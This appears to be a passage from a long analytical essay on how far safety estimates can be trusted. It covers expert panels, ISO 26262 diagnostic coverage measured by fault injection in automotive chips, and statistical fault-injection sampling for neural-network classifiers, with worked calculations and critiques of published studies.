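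That is strong evidence against the pessimists' 45%, at least for the missions the vehicle made. But those missions averaged less than three and a half hours, and several were only short tests, so they were probably easier than the mission the experts had in mind. The optimists' 18% could be far too high for missions like these, or too low for a long one under thick ice.

### When a judgement of safety risk is valid

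The Explorer study covers one panel and one type of vehicle. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, review evidence from several fields to find out when expert judgements can be trusted. They assess estimates by accuracy, certainty and calibration, which they illustrate with a jar of marbles. If the jar holds 250, a guess of 240 is more accurate than one of 230, and a narrower range is more certain. The Delft studies score calibration as statistical accuracy. A narrow range is an advantage only if the estimator is well calibrated.

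They apply these criteria whenever people use an estimate to decide on further safety measures. Some researchers instead see a risk assessment as a record of how people reached a decision, and judge it by whether the assessors can justify their choices.

There is only weak evidence that experts make better estimates than other people, although they might do so because they have information that others lack, understand the causes, or are good at forecasting. In one study, insurance underwriters were only slightly better than laypeople at judging death rates, even on questions matched to their work. Rae and Alexander say that the advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer until later. Experts then tend to give narrower ranges without being more accurate. People who estimate the risk of rare accidents have few past cases to learn from and almost never find out whether they were right.

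This doesn't show that experts are no better than laypeople at judging accident risks. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight comparisons between the two groups, none of which measured whose estimates were more accurate.

They think experts are most likely to have an advantage where the causes are local and well understood. Predicting how carbon dioxide will affect global temperature is a very different task from predicting how governments will respond. The Explorer panel was close to the favourable case, because its members judged specific faults in a machine they had built or used. The results also fit this explanation. In 2011 the panel said the engineers had not understood 12 of the 45 faults. Four of those 12 came back, compared with one of the other 33. Hindsight may have influenced the panel's answers, though.

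The evidence for groups is stronger. Suppose the true value is 10, and two experts estimate 6 and 16. Their errors are 4 and 6, but the average of their estimates is 11, which is off by only 1. If they estimate 12 and 16, the average is 14, which is off by 4, the same as their average error. The average estimate is never further off than the experts' average error, and it is closer when their estimates fall on both sides of the true value, but averaging can't correct an error that all the experts share.

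Discussion is less dependable because, although it can expose a mistake in someone's reasoning, a group may also follow its most confident member. The Explorer panel agreed on its repair probabilities together, so we can't tell from the study whether discussion made them better than an average of private answers would have been. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions improve accuracy. They mention over 30 papers that used expert opinions in Bayesian networks to estimate the risk of accidents at sea, and none of those papers showed that the method made the estimates more accurate.

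Rae and Alexander conclude that experts' risk assessments are unfit to serve as "truth-engines" that measure risk as an objective quantity. They suggest using experts to explain causes and describe the strength of the evidence. Their conclusion is sensible for the probability of a rare accident, but it seems too strong for a repair probability. Missions can test a repair within months, and the Explorer panel's answers contained useful information.

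### Absolute values and rankings

A common reply is that a judged number can help people decide which hazards to deal with first, even if it is inaccurate. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) attribute a version of this argument to the risk analyst George Apostolakis. They reject the claim that total risk figures are accurate. In benchmark exercises, estimates from teams with the same data about the same plant often differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million. They accept that the numbers could still help to set priorities, but point out that nobody has tested this against a control.

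The Explorer results support the reply for one panel. Across all pairs of a fault that recurred and one that didn't, the panel had given the recurring fault the lower repair probability in 89%, counting ties as half. Its probabilities were less accurate as absolute values. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the fault recurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The panel scored 0.121, worse than the 0.099 it would have scored by giving every fault the actual overall recurrence rate of 11%. Multiplying all the panel's recurrence probabilities by 0.4, so that they add up to about five faults, improves its score to 0.076. Nobody could have known the 11% or the 0.4 in advance, but the comparison shows that the panel's ranking of the faults contained information that the raw values obscured.

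To support the reply more generally, researchers would need to compare many panels' rankings with later records. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) made this kind of comparison in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. Two hospital teams listed and scored what could go wrong with two antibiotics, and the researchers compared the findings with the hospital trust's incident reports. Staff don't report every incident, so a mismatch could be due to either the team's errors or missing reports.

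Researchers would also need to show that the probabilities help teams rank hazards. Some teams could rank hazards using probabilities while others spent the same time ranking them by discussion alone. If both sets of rankings matched later incidents equally well, the probabilities would not have improved the rankings.

A manager can't tell from even a good ranking how many of the hazards need action. The top hazard may need none if its probability is one in a million, but the top ten may all need it if the tenth has a probability of one in 100. A ranking also leaves out the hazards that nobody thought of. In a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, the local team had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents when it did its analysis.

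## Diagnostic coverage in vehicle electronics: table values and injected faults

Engineers who design car electronics can inject thousands of faults into a chip's design before the chip exists, whereas the Explorer's engineers had to wait for missions to find out whether a fault would come back. The main purpose is to check diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that a safety mechanism detects or controls. The mechanism might be a second processor that repeats the first one's work and compares the results, or a self-test that the chip runs while the car is in use.

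ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, grades each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. The grade, called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

### Sixty, ninety or ninety-nine percent

The standard's tables list common safety mechanisms and rate the coverage each can typically achieve as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). A parity bit on a word of memory rates low because it reveals one flipped bit but not two. An error-correcting code rates high. Engineers may start from these values, but they must justify claiming them for their own design.

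The rationale is often a matter of judgement. Armato, Kehl and Fischer (2026), all at Bosch, write in *Quantifying Uncertainty in FMEDA Safety Metrics* that engineers have traditionally estimated coverage from expert judgement, historical data or common practice. They recommend fault simulation especially for the higher levels and for custom mechanisms. In *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers start with conservative estimates and refine them by fault analysis where necessary.

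A car maker that buys its chips may be unable to check the coverage value. *Obtaining Diagnostic Coverage Metrics Using Rapid Prototyping of Multicore Systems* notes that simulating faults inside the circuit is costly and that only the chip's supplier can do it. The car maker may have only the supplier's figures, such as the coverage "claimed" for each diagnostic in a table from Texas Instruments (2022).

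Suppose a part has 100 dangerous faults per billion hours. At 90% coverage, 10 of them are uncontrolled, and at 99% only 1 is. The ASIL D target is below 10 per billion hours, so 90% coverage narrowly misses it and 99% meets it easily. The target applies to the whole safety function, including its sensors and other chips, so one part can't use up all of it.

Coverage also enters the single-point fault metric (SPFM), the share of all faults that are either harmless or under control:

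SPFM = 1 − [(1 − DC₁) × λ₁ + (1 − DC₂) × λ₂ + …] / λ_total.

DC₁ is the coverage for the first kind of dangerous fault, λ₁ is the rate of that fault, and λ_total is the rate of all faults, including harmless ones. The SPFM must be at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for C and 99% for D.

With 95% coverage, the part in the example leaves 5 faults per billion hours uncontrolled, which meets the first target. But its SPFM is 1 − 5/100 = 95%, which is too low for ASIL D. If the part also has 400 harmless faults per billion hours, the SPFM rises to 1 − 5/500 = 99% and the part passes, although it is no safer. Deciding which faults are harmless can therefore matter as much as the coverage. A third metric deals with latent faults, such as a broken alarm that nobody notices until it is needed.

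Armato and colleagues calculate how uncertainty in these inputs affects the SPFM. For one stage of a processor, the resulting uncertainty was 0.53 percentage points, which could turn a narrow pass at ASIL B into a fail. They also calculate which input contributes most to the uncertainty, so engineers know where to inject more faults. Their main formula assumes that the errors are independent, although they acknowledge that one mechanism may cover several kinds of fault. If a part has ten equally frequent kinds of dangerous fault and the coverage of each is uncertain by 5 points, the SPFM is uncertain by 1.6 points when the errors are independent, but by 5 when one misjudgement affects all ten.

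### How a fault-injection test works

The engineers first choose a fault model, a simplified description of what goes wrong. A stuck-at fault holds a signal permanently at 0 or 1, as a broken connection might. A transient fault, such as one caused by a cosmic-ray neutron, flips a bit, which stays wrong until the circuit overwrites it.

Engineers then choose where and when to inject the faults. A chip has too many possibilities to test them all, so a computer usually picks signals at random and, for transient faults, random moments as well. About 10,000 injections give a margin of error of one percentage point. Efody, in *Whose fault is it?*, advises engineers to check that the sample includes any rare components with exceptionally high fault rates.

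The circuit needs something to do during the test, so the engineers also choose a workload, which is a program and its input data. They run it once without a fault and record the signals. Then they repeat the run with one fault at a time and compare each run with the recording, watching both the outputs that matter for safety and the mechanism's alarms. Each fault has one of four outcomes:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
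|---|---|---|
| Output changes | Detected | Dangerous and undetected |
| Output stays the same | Detected | Masked, at least in this run |

The measured coverage is

detected / (detected + dangerous and undetected).

If 1,000 injections produce 400 masked faults, 540 detected faults and 60 dangerous undetected ones, the coverage is 540/600 = 90%.

The masked faults are the hardest to interpret. Some can never do harm because nothing reads the part of the circuit they affect, while others would do harm with different input data. A run may also end while a fault is still spreading, and Efody writes that engineers then usually assume the fault would do harm.

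### Expected and measured coverage in one chip

*Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, by Likhopoy, Park and colleagues from Samsung and Siemens, compares estimated diagnostic coverage with coverage measured by fault injection for a chip component that runs neural networks for a car's video sensing. The team first estimated the coverage of the component's self-test for each of six blocks and weighted the estimates by each block's share of the fault rate. The component needed 90% coverage for ASIL B, and the team added 1.21 points for sampling error, which made the target 91.21%. They then injected stuck-at faults using an emulator, hardware that imitates a chip much faster than ordinary simulation.

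| Block | Share of fault rate | Expected coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing unit 0 | 31.35% | 96% | 96.44% |
| Processing unit 1 | 31.35% | 96% | 96.44% |
| Memory access | 17.9% | 90% | 83.92% |
| Processing unit 2 | 10.86% | 80% | 86.43% |
| Peripherals | 6.48% | 80% | 81.82% |
| Controller | 2.04% | 60% | 63.38% |
| Whole component | 100% | 91.41% | 91.49% |

The totals are almost identical partly because two errors of about 6 points cancelled out. In the memory-access block, 16% of the faults went undetected instead of the expected 10%.

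The close match is weak evidence that the estimates were good, because the team kept revising the self-test until the result passed. The first version detected 36.70% of the faults injected into processing unit 0, and the fifth detected 90.26%. Processing unit 2 took eight rounds to get from 38.29% to 81.96%. These revisions improved the chip, since it is supposed to run the same tests in the car. But they made the expected coverage a target, so the comparison can't show how well the team would have predicted the coverage of a finished design.

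Judgement also affected the measurement. Experts reviewed faults that had produced neither an alarm nor a wrong output and declared 850 of them safe. Without those decisions, the total would have been about 87%, below the 90% needed for ASIL B. Some of the decisions are easy to defend because the fault doesn't affect the output, as with a fault in a counter used only for debugging. The experts also classed faults in features the software didn't use as safe, although, according to the same paper, software engineers generally won't guarantee that such features stay unused.

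The team's formula differs from the one above. It counts faults known to be harmless as covered and all other silent faults as missed, so it is closer to the SPFM. The same injections give very different values under other rules:

| Rule for faults with no visible effect | Processing unit 0 | Memory access | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count harmless ones as covered, the rest as missed (the team's rule) | 96% | 84% | 63% |
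| Leave out harmless ones, count the rest as missed | 96% | 76% | 13% |
| Leave them all out | 97% | 98% | 72% |

The choice makes little difference for processing unit 0 but a large one for the controller. Of the 4,582 faults on the controller's list, 2,532 were in parts of the circuit that nothing reads, and the self-test raised an alarm for only 241. A reader who sees "63% coverage" could easily think the self-test catches most of the controller's faults.

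### Experts against a circuit simulator

Sini, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an automatic approach for hardware verification according to ISO 26262*, compared experts with a simulator on the same faults. The circuit, which a company had rated ASIL D, checks the power consumption of a self-driving car's video interface. Experts and a simulation program each classified 18 ways that the circuit's resistors and capacitor could fail, and they agreed on 11. The program was stricter in five cases and more lenient in two. Apart from its microprocessor, the circuit had no means of detecting faults, so the study tested how people separate dangerous faults from harmless ones and did not test diagnostic coverage.

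The program's answers weren't necessarily better than the experts'. It classified a failure as dangerous if the output shifted by more than 5% in either direction or the current more than doubled. In three of the five cases where it was stricter, the experts had called the failure safe because the circuit would read too high, which presumably would cause only a false alarm. In the two cases where it was more lenient, the experts expected a missing reading or one that was too low, which the simulation didn't reproduce.

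The paper gives totals of 9.9 dangerous failures per billion hours from the program and 10.1 from the experts, on opposite sides of the ASIL D limit. These totals contradict the paper's own list of failures, where the program's dangerous failures add up to about 2 per billion hours more than the experts'. Whichever figures are right, how a few failures are classified could decide whether a design this close to the limit passes.

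### Two tools, two safety levels

Simulators, like experts, can give different estimates of the same coverage. Bhowmik, Babukutty and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Functional Safety EDA Framework for Accurate Diagnostic Coverage Estimation*, tested commercial tools from Cadence and Synopsys by injecting the same 422 faults into a small memory buffer. The counts give a coverage of 70% for the Cadence tool and 60% for the Synopsys tool.

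They then tested AutoSoC, an open-source chip design for cars, this time with each tool's own list of faults. The Cadence tool measured 98.36%, above the 97% needed for ASIL C, and the Synopsys tool measured 96.12%, below it. The share of dangerous faults that went undetected was more than twice as large in the Synopsys result.

Part of the difference comes from how the tools treat duplicated modules. When an engineer injects a fault at the input of one copy, the Cadence tool applies it to the wire that feeds both copies, while the Synopsys tool can confine it to one. A mechanism that compares the copies may miss a fault that affects both in the same way. Both kinds of fault could occur in a real chip, so a thorough test needs both. Each tool also omits some faults that the other can inject.

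Bhowmik and colleagues combined the tools and initially got 95.88% coverage, enough only for ASIL B. Reclassifying some faults raised the figure to 97.79%, enough for ASIL C. They call the combined result more accurate. It does cover more kinds of fault, but nobody knows the chip's true coverage.

### What the workload leaves out

The margin of error from random sampling doesn't include error caused by an unsuitable workload. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults, all of them potentially dangerous, but the workload uses only half of the circuit. The mechanism detects 475 of the 500 faults in that half. The other 500 appear to be masked and are left out of the calculation, so the measured coverage is 95%. If the mechanism would catch only 400 of those other 500 in real driving, the true coverage is 87.5%. Injecting more faults with the same workload would narrow the margin of error without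 correcting the estimate.

Kaja, Gerlin and colleagues, in *A Statistical and Model-Driven Approach for Comprehensive Fault Propagation Analysis*, injected faults into two processor designs running four programs. The share of faults that reached the processor's outputs changed little with sample size but depended on the program. In Ayatolahi (2021), *Towards Accurate Estimation of Error Sensitivity in Computer Systems*, the share of flipped bits that silently corrupted a program's result ranged from 20% to 50% across programs. For most programs, this share also changed significantly with the input data.

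Workloads also tend to miss error-handling code. In *Evaluating Distortion in Fault Injection Experiments*, Van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum measured how much of various programs a workload runs, because a fault in code that never runs can't have any effect. Similar tests of two file-compression programs reached 74% of the code in bzip2 but only 43% in gzip. In bzip2, they ran 84% of the code for normal operation, 34% of the code for corrupted files and none of the code for operating-system errors. Some fault-injection tools, including the one described in *ProFIPy* (2020), can skip code that the workload doesn't reach. This saves time, but engineers learn nothing about how the system handles faults there.

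Van der Kouwe and colleagues recommend workloads that resemble real use and include bad input. For a self-test, the Samsung and Siemens team found that ordinary software exercised too little of the chip, so they wrote data patterns that made faults easier to see. Using these patterns is sensible if the car will run them too, but if the mechanism has to catch faults during normal driving, they could overstate its diagnostic coverage.

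### Simulated faults and particle beams

A good workload doesn't help much if the injected faults are unlike real ones. The Samsung and Siemens test covered only permanent stuck-at faults, so its 91.49% doesn't measure how well the self-test handles a brief bit flip. Ayatolahi cites a simulation study in which flipping bits through software reproduced 98–99% of the types of error caused by bit flips inside the processor, while injecting faults at the processor's pins reproduced only 9–12%.

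Armato and colleagues consider a simulation that models the individual logic gates the most accurate, but it is slow. They write that engineers therefore often use a coarser model and correct the result by expert judgement, which the test was supposed to replace.

For transient faults, engineers can compare a simulation with a real chip in a particle beam, which causes as many bit flips in hours as would normally occur in years. Ayatolahi cites one comparison in which simulations and neutron-beam experiments gave similar error rates. An older comparison found large differences between four injection methods on one real-time system, so the agreement may not extend to other methods and systems.

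Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024), in *Trikarenos*, exposed a fault-tolerant processor chip to neutrons and protons and compared the results with simulated injection. The chip's error-correction system repaired every fault in the memory it protected. The beam tests also gave estimates of how often bits flip, which injection can't provide. The highest was 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit, which is the chance of a flip if one particle passes through each square centimetre. About 13 high-energy neutrons per hour pass through a square centimetre at sea level. If the estimate holds for these neutrons, one megabyte of memory would suffer about 1,200 flips per billion hours. Many would be harmless, but the rate is so far above the ASIL D limit of 10 that the error correction has to work almost every time.

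A beam test needs a finished chip, and by then changing the design is expensive. The test also doesn't reproduce a cracked solder joint or a wire that wears out. Agreement with beam test results therefore supports the coverage estimate for transient faults, but the estimate for permanent faults still depends on the fault model.

### Bugs written by rules and by language models

ISO 26262's hardware metrics leave out software bugs, because a bug is present in every copy of the program and doesn't arise at random like a broken wire. Engineers can still inject bugs to see how a system responds, but they have to decide which bugs are realistic.

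De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, compared two ways of creating faults to inject in OpenStack, a widely used open-source cloud platform. One uses the *ProFIPy* tool, which makes small changes according to hand-written rules, such as deleting a function call. The other has a large language model rewrite a function to contain a realistic bug. The researchers fine-tuned two models for this, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 5,007 real bugs from Python projects.

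The researchers ran 122 scenarios, each with one altered function in either Nova, which manages virtual machines, or Cinder, which manages storage. The workload started a virtual machine, attached a disk, wrote data to it, read the data back, rebooted the machine and deleted everything. They checked the replies to requests, the state of the machine and disk, the error logs, and whether the altered code had run.

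On the 37 functions that all three methods had altered, the rule-based bugs caused 19 visible failures, DeepSeek's 18 and Qwen's 22. The kinds of failure differed more, especially in Nova:

| Outcome in Nova | Rules | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service crashes at start-up | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Request fails immediately | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Error appears late | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Request reports success, but the result is unusable | 7 | 2 | 4 |
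| No failure seen | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Scenarios | 23 | 21 | 22 |

The differences in crashes and false successes remain among the 20 Nova functions that all three methods altered, so the choice of functions doesn't explain them. De Rosa and colleagues suggest that the models tend to make broader changes, which are more likely to stop a service. The small rule-based changes more often let the service continue with wrong data.

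These differences could greatly change a coverage value. A monitor that catches every failure except the false successes would catch 56% of the failures from the rule-based bugs (9 of 16), 85% of those from DeepSeek's bugs and 73% of those from Qwen's. Engineers who tested it only with DeepSeek's bugs could therefore greatly overestimate its coverage.

The study doesn't show which percentage would be closest to the truth, because it didn't compare the injected bugs with failures in real OpenStack installations. It used one workload, two services and an old version of OpenStack that requires Python 2.7, and it discarded any generated bug that wouldn't run on it. It also didn't check that each rewritten function contained exactly one bug, or that it behaved differently from the original. The samples are small, so the 95% range for the share of start-up crashes runs from 14% to 50% for DeepSeek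 and from 10% to 43% for Qwen. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write quite different bugs.

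## What a fault-injection campaign costs: two image classifiers

Nobody knows the true diagnostic coverage of the chips in the previous section, so the error in the measured values is also unknown. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, avoided this problem by choosing two image-classifying neural networks small enough to test completely. They injected every possible single fault of one kind into each network, so they could check how close the result from a sample of injections comes to the result from all of them.

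The measured coefficient is the probability that a memory fault makes the network misclassify images. A risk model for a self-driving car could multiply this probability by the rate of such faults.

### Every fault in two networks

ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and both get about 92% right. Each network calculates in layers, using numbers called weights that are set during training. ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights and MobileNetV2 has about 2.2 million. The computer stores each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 for the digits.

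The team injected two stuck-at faults for each bit (at 0 and at 1), so ResNet-20 has 268,346 × 32 × 2 = 17,174,144 possible faults. For each one, they ran all 10,000 test images through the network and classed the fault as critical if it led to wrong predictions. This took about 37 days on a computer with one consumer graphics card, or 0.19 seconds per fault. MobileNetV2 has 141,029,376 possible faults and took about 54 days.

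*An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.16% of the faults in ResNet-20 and 1.11% of those in MobileNetV2 were critical. Half of the faults could not have done any harm, because they stuck a bit at the value it already held. About 2.3% of the faults that did change a bit in ResNet-20 were critical.

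These rates have no sampling error, but they still depend on the fault model, the images and the definition of a critical fault. Neither paper gives how many images a fault had to spoil to count as critical.

### How many faults to sample

In *Statistical Fault Injection*, Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009) complained that engineers who injected a random sample of faults never stated how much confidence the results deserved. The paper proposed a way to calculate how many injections are needed for a chosen margin of error.

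Suppose a share p of the N possible faults is critical, and an engineer injects n of them at random. The share in the sample will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Since the engineer never injects the same fault twice, the error is smaller when the sample makes up much of the list, by a factor of √((N − n)/(N − 1)). The margin of error e is t times the result, where t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%:

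e = t × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1)/(t²p(1 − p))).

The engineer doesn't know p, but p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so using that value gives a sample that is large enough whatever the true rate. For ResNet-20, with a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, t²p(1 − p) is 1.6641 and e²(N − 1) is 1,717.4. Then

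n = 17,174,144 / (1 + 1,717.4/1.6641) ≈ 16,625.

At 0.19 seconds each, these injections would take about 52 minutes instead of 37 days. MobileNetV2 has eight times as many possible faults but needs only 14 more injections, because the required sample size hardly depends on the number of possible faults once that number is much larger than the sample.

### Layers and bits need their own samples

Engineers often want to know which layers or bits are most vulnerable, so they can protect those and save money on the rest. A random sample of the whole network is poor evidence for this. ResNet-20's first layer has only 432 weights, so it gets 27 of the 16,625 injections. If none of the 27 is critical, the zero-failure bound on the layer's rate of critical faults is still about 11%.

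A random sample estimates the overall share of critical faults well even when the faults are very different, but it puts too few injections in a small layer to estimate that layer's share. Ruospo and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the formula's assumption that every fault has the same chance of being critical, which is false when layers differ.

The remedy is to apply the formula separately to each layer, or to each bit position within each layer, which makes 20 × 32 = 640 groups in ResNet-20. Small groups need almost all their faults tested. Each bit position in the first layer has 864 possible faults, and the formula gives a sample size of 821.

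| Sampling scheme for ResNet-20 | Injections | Share of all faults | Average margin for a layer, in points | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 0.1% | 1.57 | 52 minutes |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 1.8% | 0.19 | 16 hours |
| Each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 28% | 0.06 | 11 days |
| The same groups, data-aware | 207,837 | 1.21% | 0.08 | 11 hours |
| Every fault | 17,174,144 | 100% | none | 37 days |

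The times for the samples assume the average speed of the full campaign.

The data-aware scheme saves injections by assuming a different p for each bit position. In ResNet-20's largest layers, each position has 73,728 possible faults. The formula calls for 13,577 injections if p is 0.5 but only 653 if p is 0.01. To choose p, the team calculated D, the average amount by which flipping that bit changes a weight, and set

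p = 0.5 × (D − D_min)/(D_max − D_min),

where D_min and D_max are the smallest and largest values among the 32 bits. They left out extreme values of D when finding this range and gave those bits a p of 0.5.

This p is an assumption about what the campaign is supposed to measure. A larger change in a weight is plausibly more likely to cause a wrong answer, but the formula that turns the change into a probability is a judgement. Taken literally, the formula gives the bit with the smallest average change a probability of zero and therefore no injections.

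The full campaign shows that the assumption was safe for these networks. No fault in the 20 lowest bits of ResNet-20's weights or the 23 lowest bits of MobileNetV2's was critical. An engineer with a new network, perhaps one that stores its weights in another format, wouldn't have a full campaign to check the assumption against.

### A margin as large as the rate

A margin of one percentage point is nearly as large as ResNet-20's true rate of 1.16%. An estimate of 1.16% plus or minus one point ranges from 0.16% to 2.16%, so the coefficient could be wrong by a factor of seven.

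The sample of 16,625 has a margin of about 0.21 points at the true rate, smaller than the stated margin, because the calculation assumed a p of 0.5. But an engineer who expects a rate near 1% and still asks for a one-point margin will calculate that about 760 injections are enough, and will get a range too wide to be useful.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend setting the margin as a fraction of the expected rate, between a tenth and a half. If r is that fraction and the list of faults is long, the sample size is about

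n = t²(1 − p)/(r²p).

Estimating a rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value, or 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.99/(0.1² × 0.01) ≈ 38,000 injections. That would take about two hours at ResNet-20's speed. For the same relative precision, a rate of 0.1% requires 380,000 injections, and a rate of 0.01% requires 3.8 million, which would take about eight days.

A margin that is too wide can also make the stated confidence false. With a margin of four percentage points and an expected rate of 1%, the standard formula requires only 24 trials. McGrath and Burke calculate that the resulting "95%" range would contain the true rate 21% of the time. In the other 79% of cases, the trials produce no failures and the standard formula gives a range from zero to zero. The zero-failure bound would instead give an upper limit of about 12%.

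### Sampling in rounds

Assuming that p is 0.5 leads to far more injections than necessary when the margin is small. For a margin of 0.1 points at 99% confidence, the formula gives 1,517,100 injections in ResNet-20, although about 76,000 would be enough at the true rate. Ruospo and colleagues therefore inject faults in rounds. They assume 0.5 for a small first round, use its result to calculate the size of the next, and stop when the margin calculated from all the results is small enough.

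In one run, the target margin was one percentage point. The first 670 injections gave an estimated rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. Another 206 brought the estimate to 1.28% and the margin to 0.98 points, so the run stopped at 876 injections. Even with the target met, the range extended from 0.30% to 2.26%.

With a goal of 0.1 points, the method needed about 70,000 injections on average over ten runs, 95% fewer than the single large sample. At ResNet-20's speed, that cuts the time from more than three days to under four hours. The same paper cites an earlier project that used rounds to shorten a computer processor's testing from 23 days to 27 hours.

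The 70,000 is slightly below the 76,000 that the true rate requires, probably in part because runs that find few critical faults by chance have a smaller calculated margin and stop sooner. This makes the final estimates a little too low on average. The problem is worse if the first round, about 1,850 injections for the 0.1-point goal, finds no critical faults. The calculated margin is then zero and the run ends, although the zero-failure bound is still 0.16%. In a layer with a true rate of 0.1%, this would happen about one time in six. Engineers can avoid it by using the zero-failure bound whenever a round finds no critical faults.

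The reported savings also depend on which scheme is used for comparison. For a one-point margin in every layer, the paper reports that rounds save 99.7% of the injections in MobileNetV2 compared with a scheme that sampled every bit position as well. Compared with the scheme that samples only layers, they save 95%, the same as for ResNet-20.

Rounds don't help when the target margin requires injecting nearly every fault. For a margin of 0.01 points in a MobileNetV2 layer with 55,296 possible faults, both methods inject over 99% of them. In a layer with 26 million possible faults and a similar failure rate, rounds reduce the share injected from 86% to about 24%.

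### Vision transformers

Newer image classifiers called vision transformers divide a picture into patches and calculate how the patches relate to one another. Even small ones have too many possible faults for a full campaign. *SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) tested ViT-Tiny, whose 5.5 million parameters (weights and other learned numbers) contain 177 million bits that could flip. At 10 seconds per injection, flipping each bit once would take about 56 years.

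The team injected 16,538 random flips in 46.6 hours and found a failure rate of 2.93%, with a margin of error of 0.34 percentage points at 99% confidence. They counted a fault as a failure if it reduced the network's accuracy by more than a set tolerance or produced invalid numbers. About 93% of the failures were catastrophic, and most of the other flips had no effect. Testing a network with four times as many parameters took only nine hours, partly because the team ran 128 images per fault instead of 1,000.

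The team then moved from the whole network to its layers, the components within layers and the bits, using the rate from each level to plan the samples for the next. Assuming a rate of 3%, they needed about 280 injections per layer for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Testing all 15 layers took 7.7 hours.

The layer that mattered most was the final normalisation layer, which rescales the values just before the network gives its answer. The team had planned for a failure rate of 3%, but this layer's rate was 11.1%, so the margin of error was 3.7 percentage points instead of two. The estimates are still precise enough to distinguish this layer from the main processing blocks, whose rates ranged from 1.8% to 4.3%, but not to rank most of those blocks against one another.

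Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, which can change a number by a factor of up to 2¹²⁸, led to failure in 449 of 514 tests. The team estimates that this bit accounts for about 96% of all failures, so protecting that one bit of the 32 could prevent most of them.

The evidence that the other bits are harmless was much weaker at first. The team assumed a failure rate of 0.1% for the sign bit and each of the 23 digit bits, so it ran only five tests per bit. Five tests without a failure put an upper limit of 45% on a bit's failure rate. For the larger network, the team ran 4,600 tests on the digit bits, again without a failure, which lowers the limit for those bits as a group to about 0.07%.

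The overall rate of 2.93% is also not quite the probability that a flip at a random place in memory causes a failure. For each injection, Bhaduri and colleagues first picked one of the network's blocks of parameters at random and then a number within it. A block of 192 numbers was as likely to be chosen as one of 147,456, so small blocks received far more than their share of the injections.

Uneven sampling is fine if the engineer corrects for it afterwards. Suppose 90% of stored values fall in a range where a flip causes failure 0.1% of the time, and the other 10% fall in a range where it causes failure 20% of the time. If half the injections go to each range, about 10% of all injections will cause failures. Weighting each range's failure rate by its share of stored values gives the correct rate, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%.

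Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *TreeFI*. For each layer and bit position, they group the stored values into ranges within which a flip has a similar numerical effect. They give more injections to ranges that are common or where the result of a flip is hard to predict, then weight the results by how often each range occurs. They compared the method with a full campaign on ResNet8, a small network, this time flipping bits in the values that pass between layers. They ran all the sampling methods with a target of a one-point margin at 99% confidence for every bit position in every layer.

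| Method | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Data-aware | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| Rounds | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

TreeFI's average error was well within one point, and in the most vulnerable layers it was smaller than the other methods' errors. Sampling in rounds took more injections than the data-aware scheme here, because the early rounds used many of them on bits that turned out not to matter. On DeiT-Tiny, a vision transformer, TreeFI covered the whole network in 6 hours 42 minutes, while the data-aware scheme took 111.5 hours for the first three layers.

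TreeFI also relies on a guess, since it predicts the risk in each range from how much a flip changes the value. The guess determines where the injections go, while the weights come from counting the stored values, so a moderately wrong guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. A very wrong guess can still leave an important range with too few injections. When Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings for the risk score, 28 produced errors of more than one point for some layer and bit.

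### Random sampling and guided search

An engineer who wants to find and fix weaknesses may not need a failure rate. It then makes sense to aim the injections where a fault is most likely to be dangerous. *InjectV* (Lentini, Fardo and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with random sampling on a simulated processor running a program that checks a PIN. With 46,067 injections each, the guided search found 48 security violations and random sampling found two.

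Dividing 48 by 46,067 gives 0.1%, but that figure depends on where the researchers aimed, so it is not the probability that a fault breaks the program's security. A better search would have produced a higher figure from the same program. The random sample does estimate the share of dangerous faults, at about 0.004%, but it found only two, so the 95% range runs from about 0.0005% to 0.016%. The researchers' estimate that random sampling would need 24 times as many injections to find as many violations is just as uncertain.

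The random rate suits a risk model of faults caused by cosmic rays, because the particles strike at random. It could greatly understate the danger from an attacker, who can choose where to cause faults. The guided result doesn't give the probability of a successful attack either, since that also depends on the attacker's skill, equipment and number of attempts.

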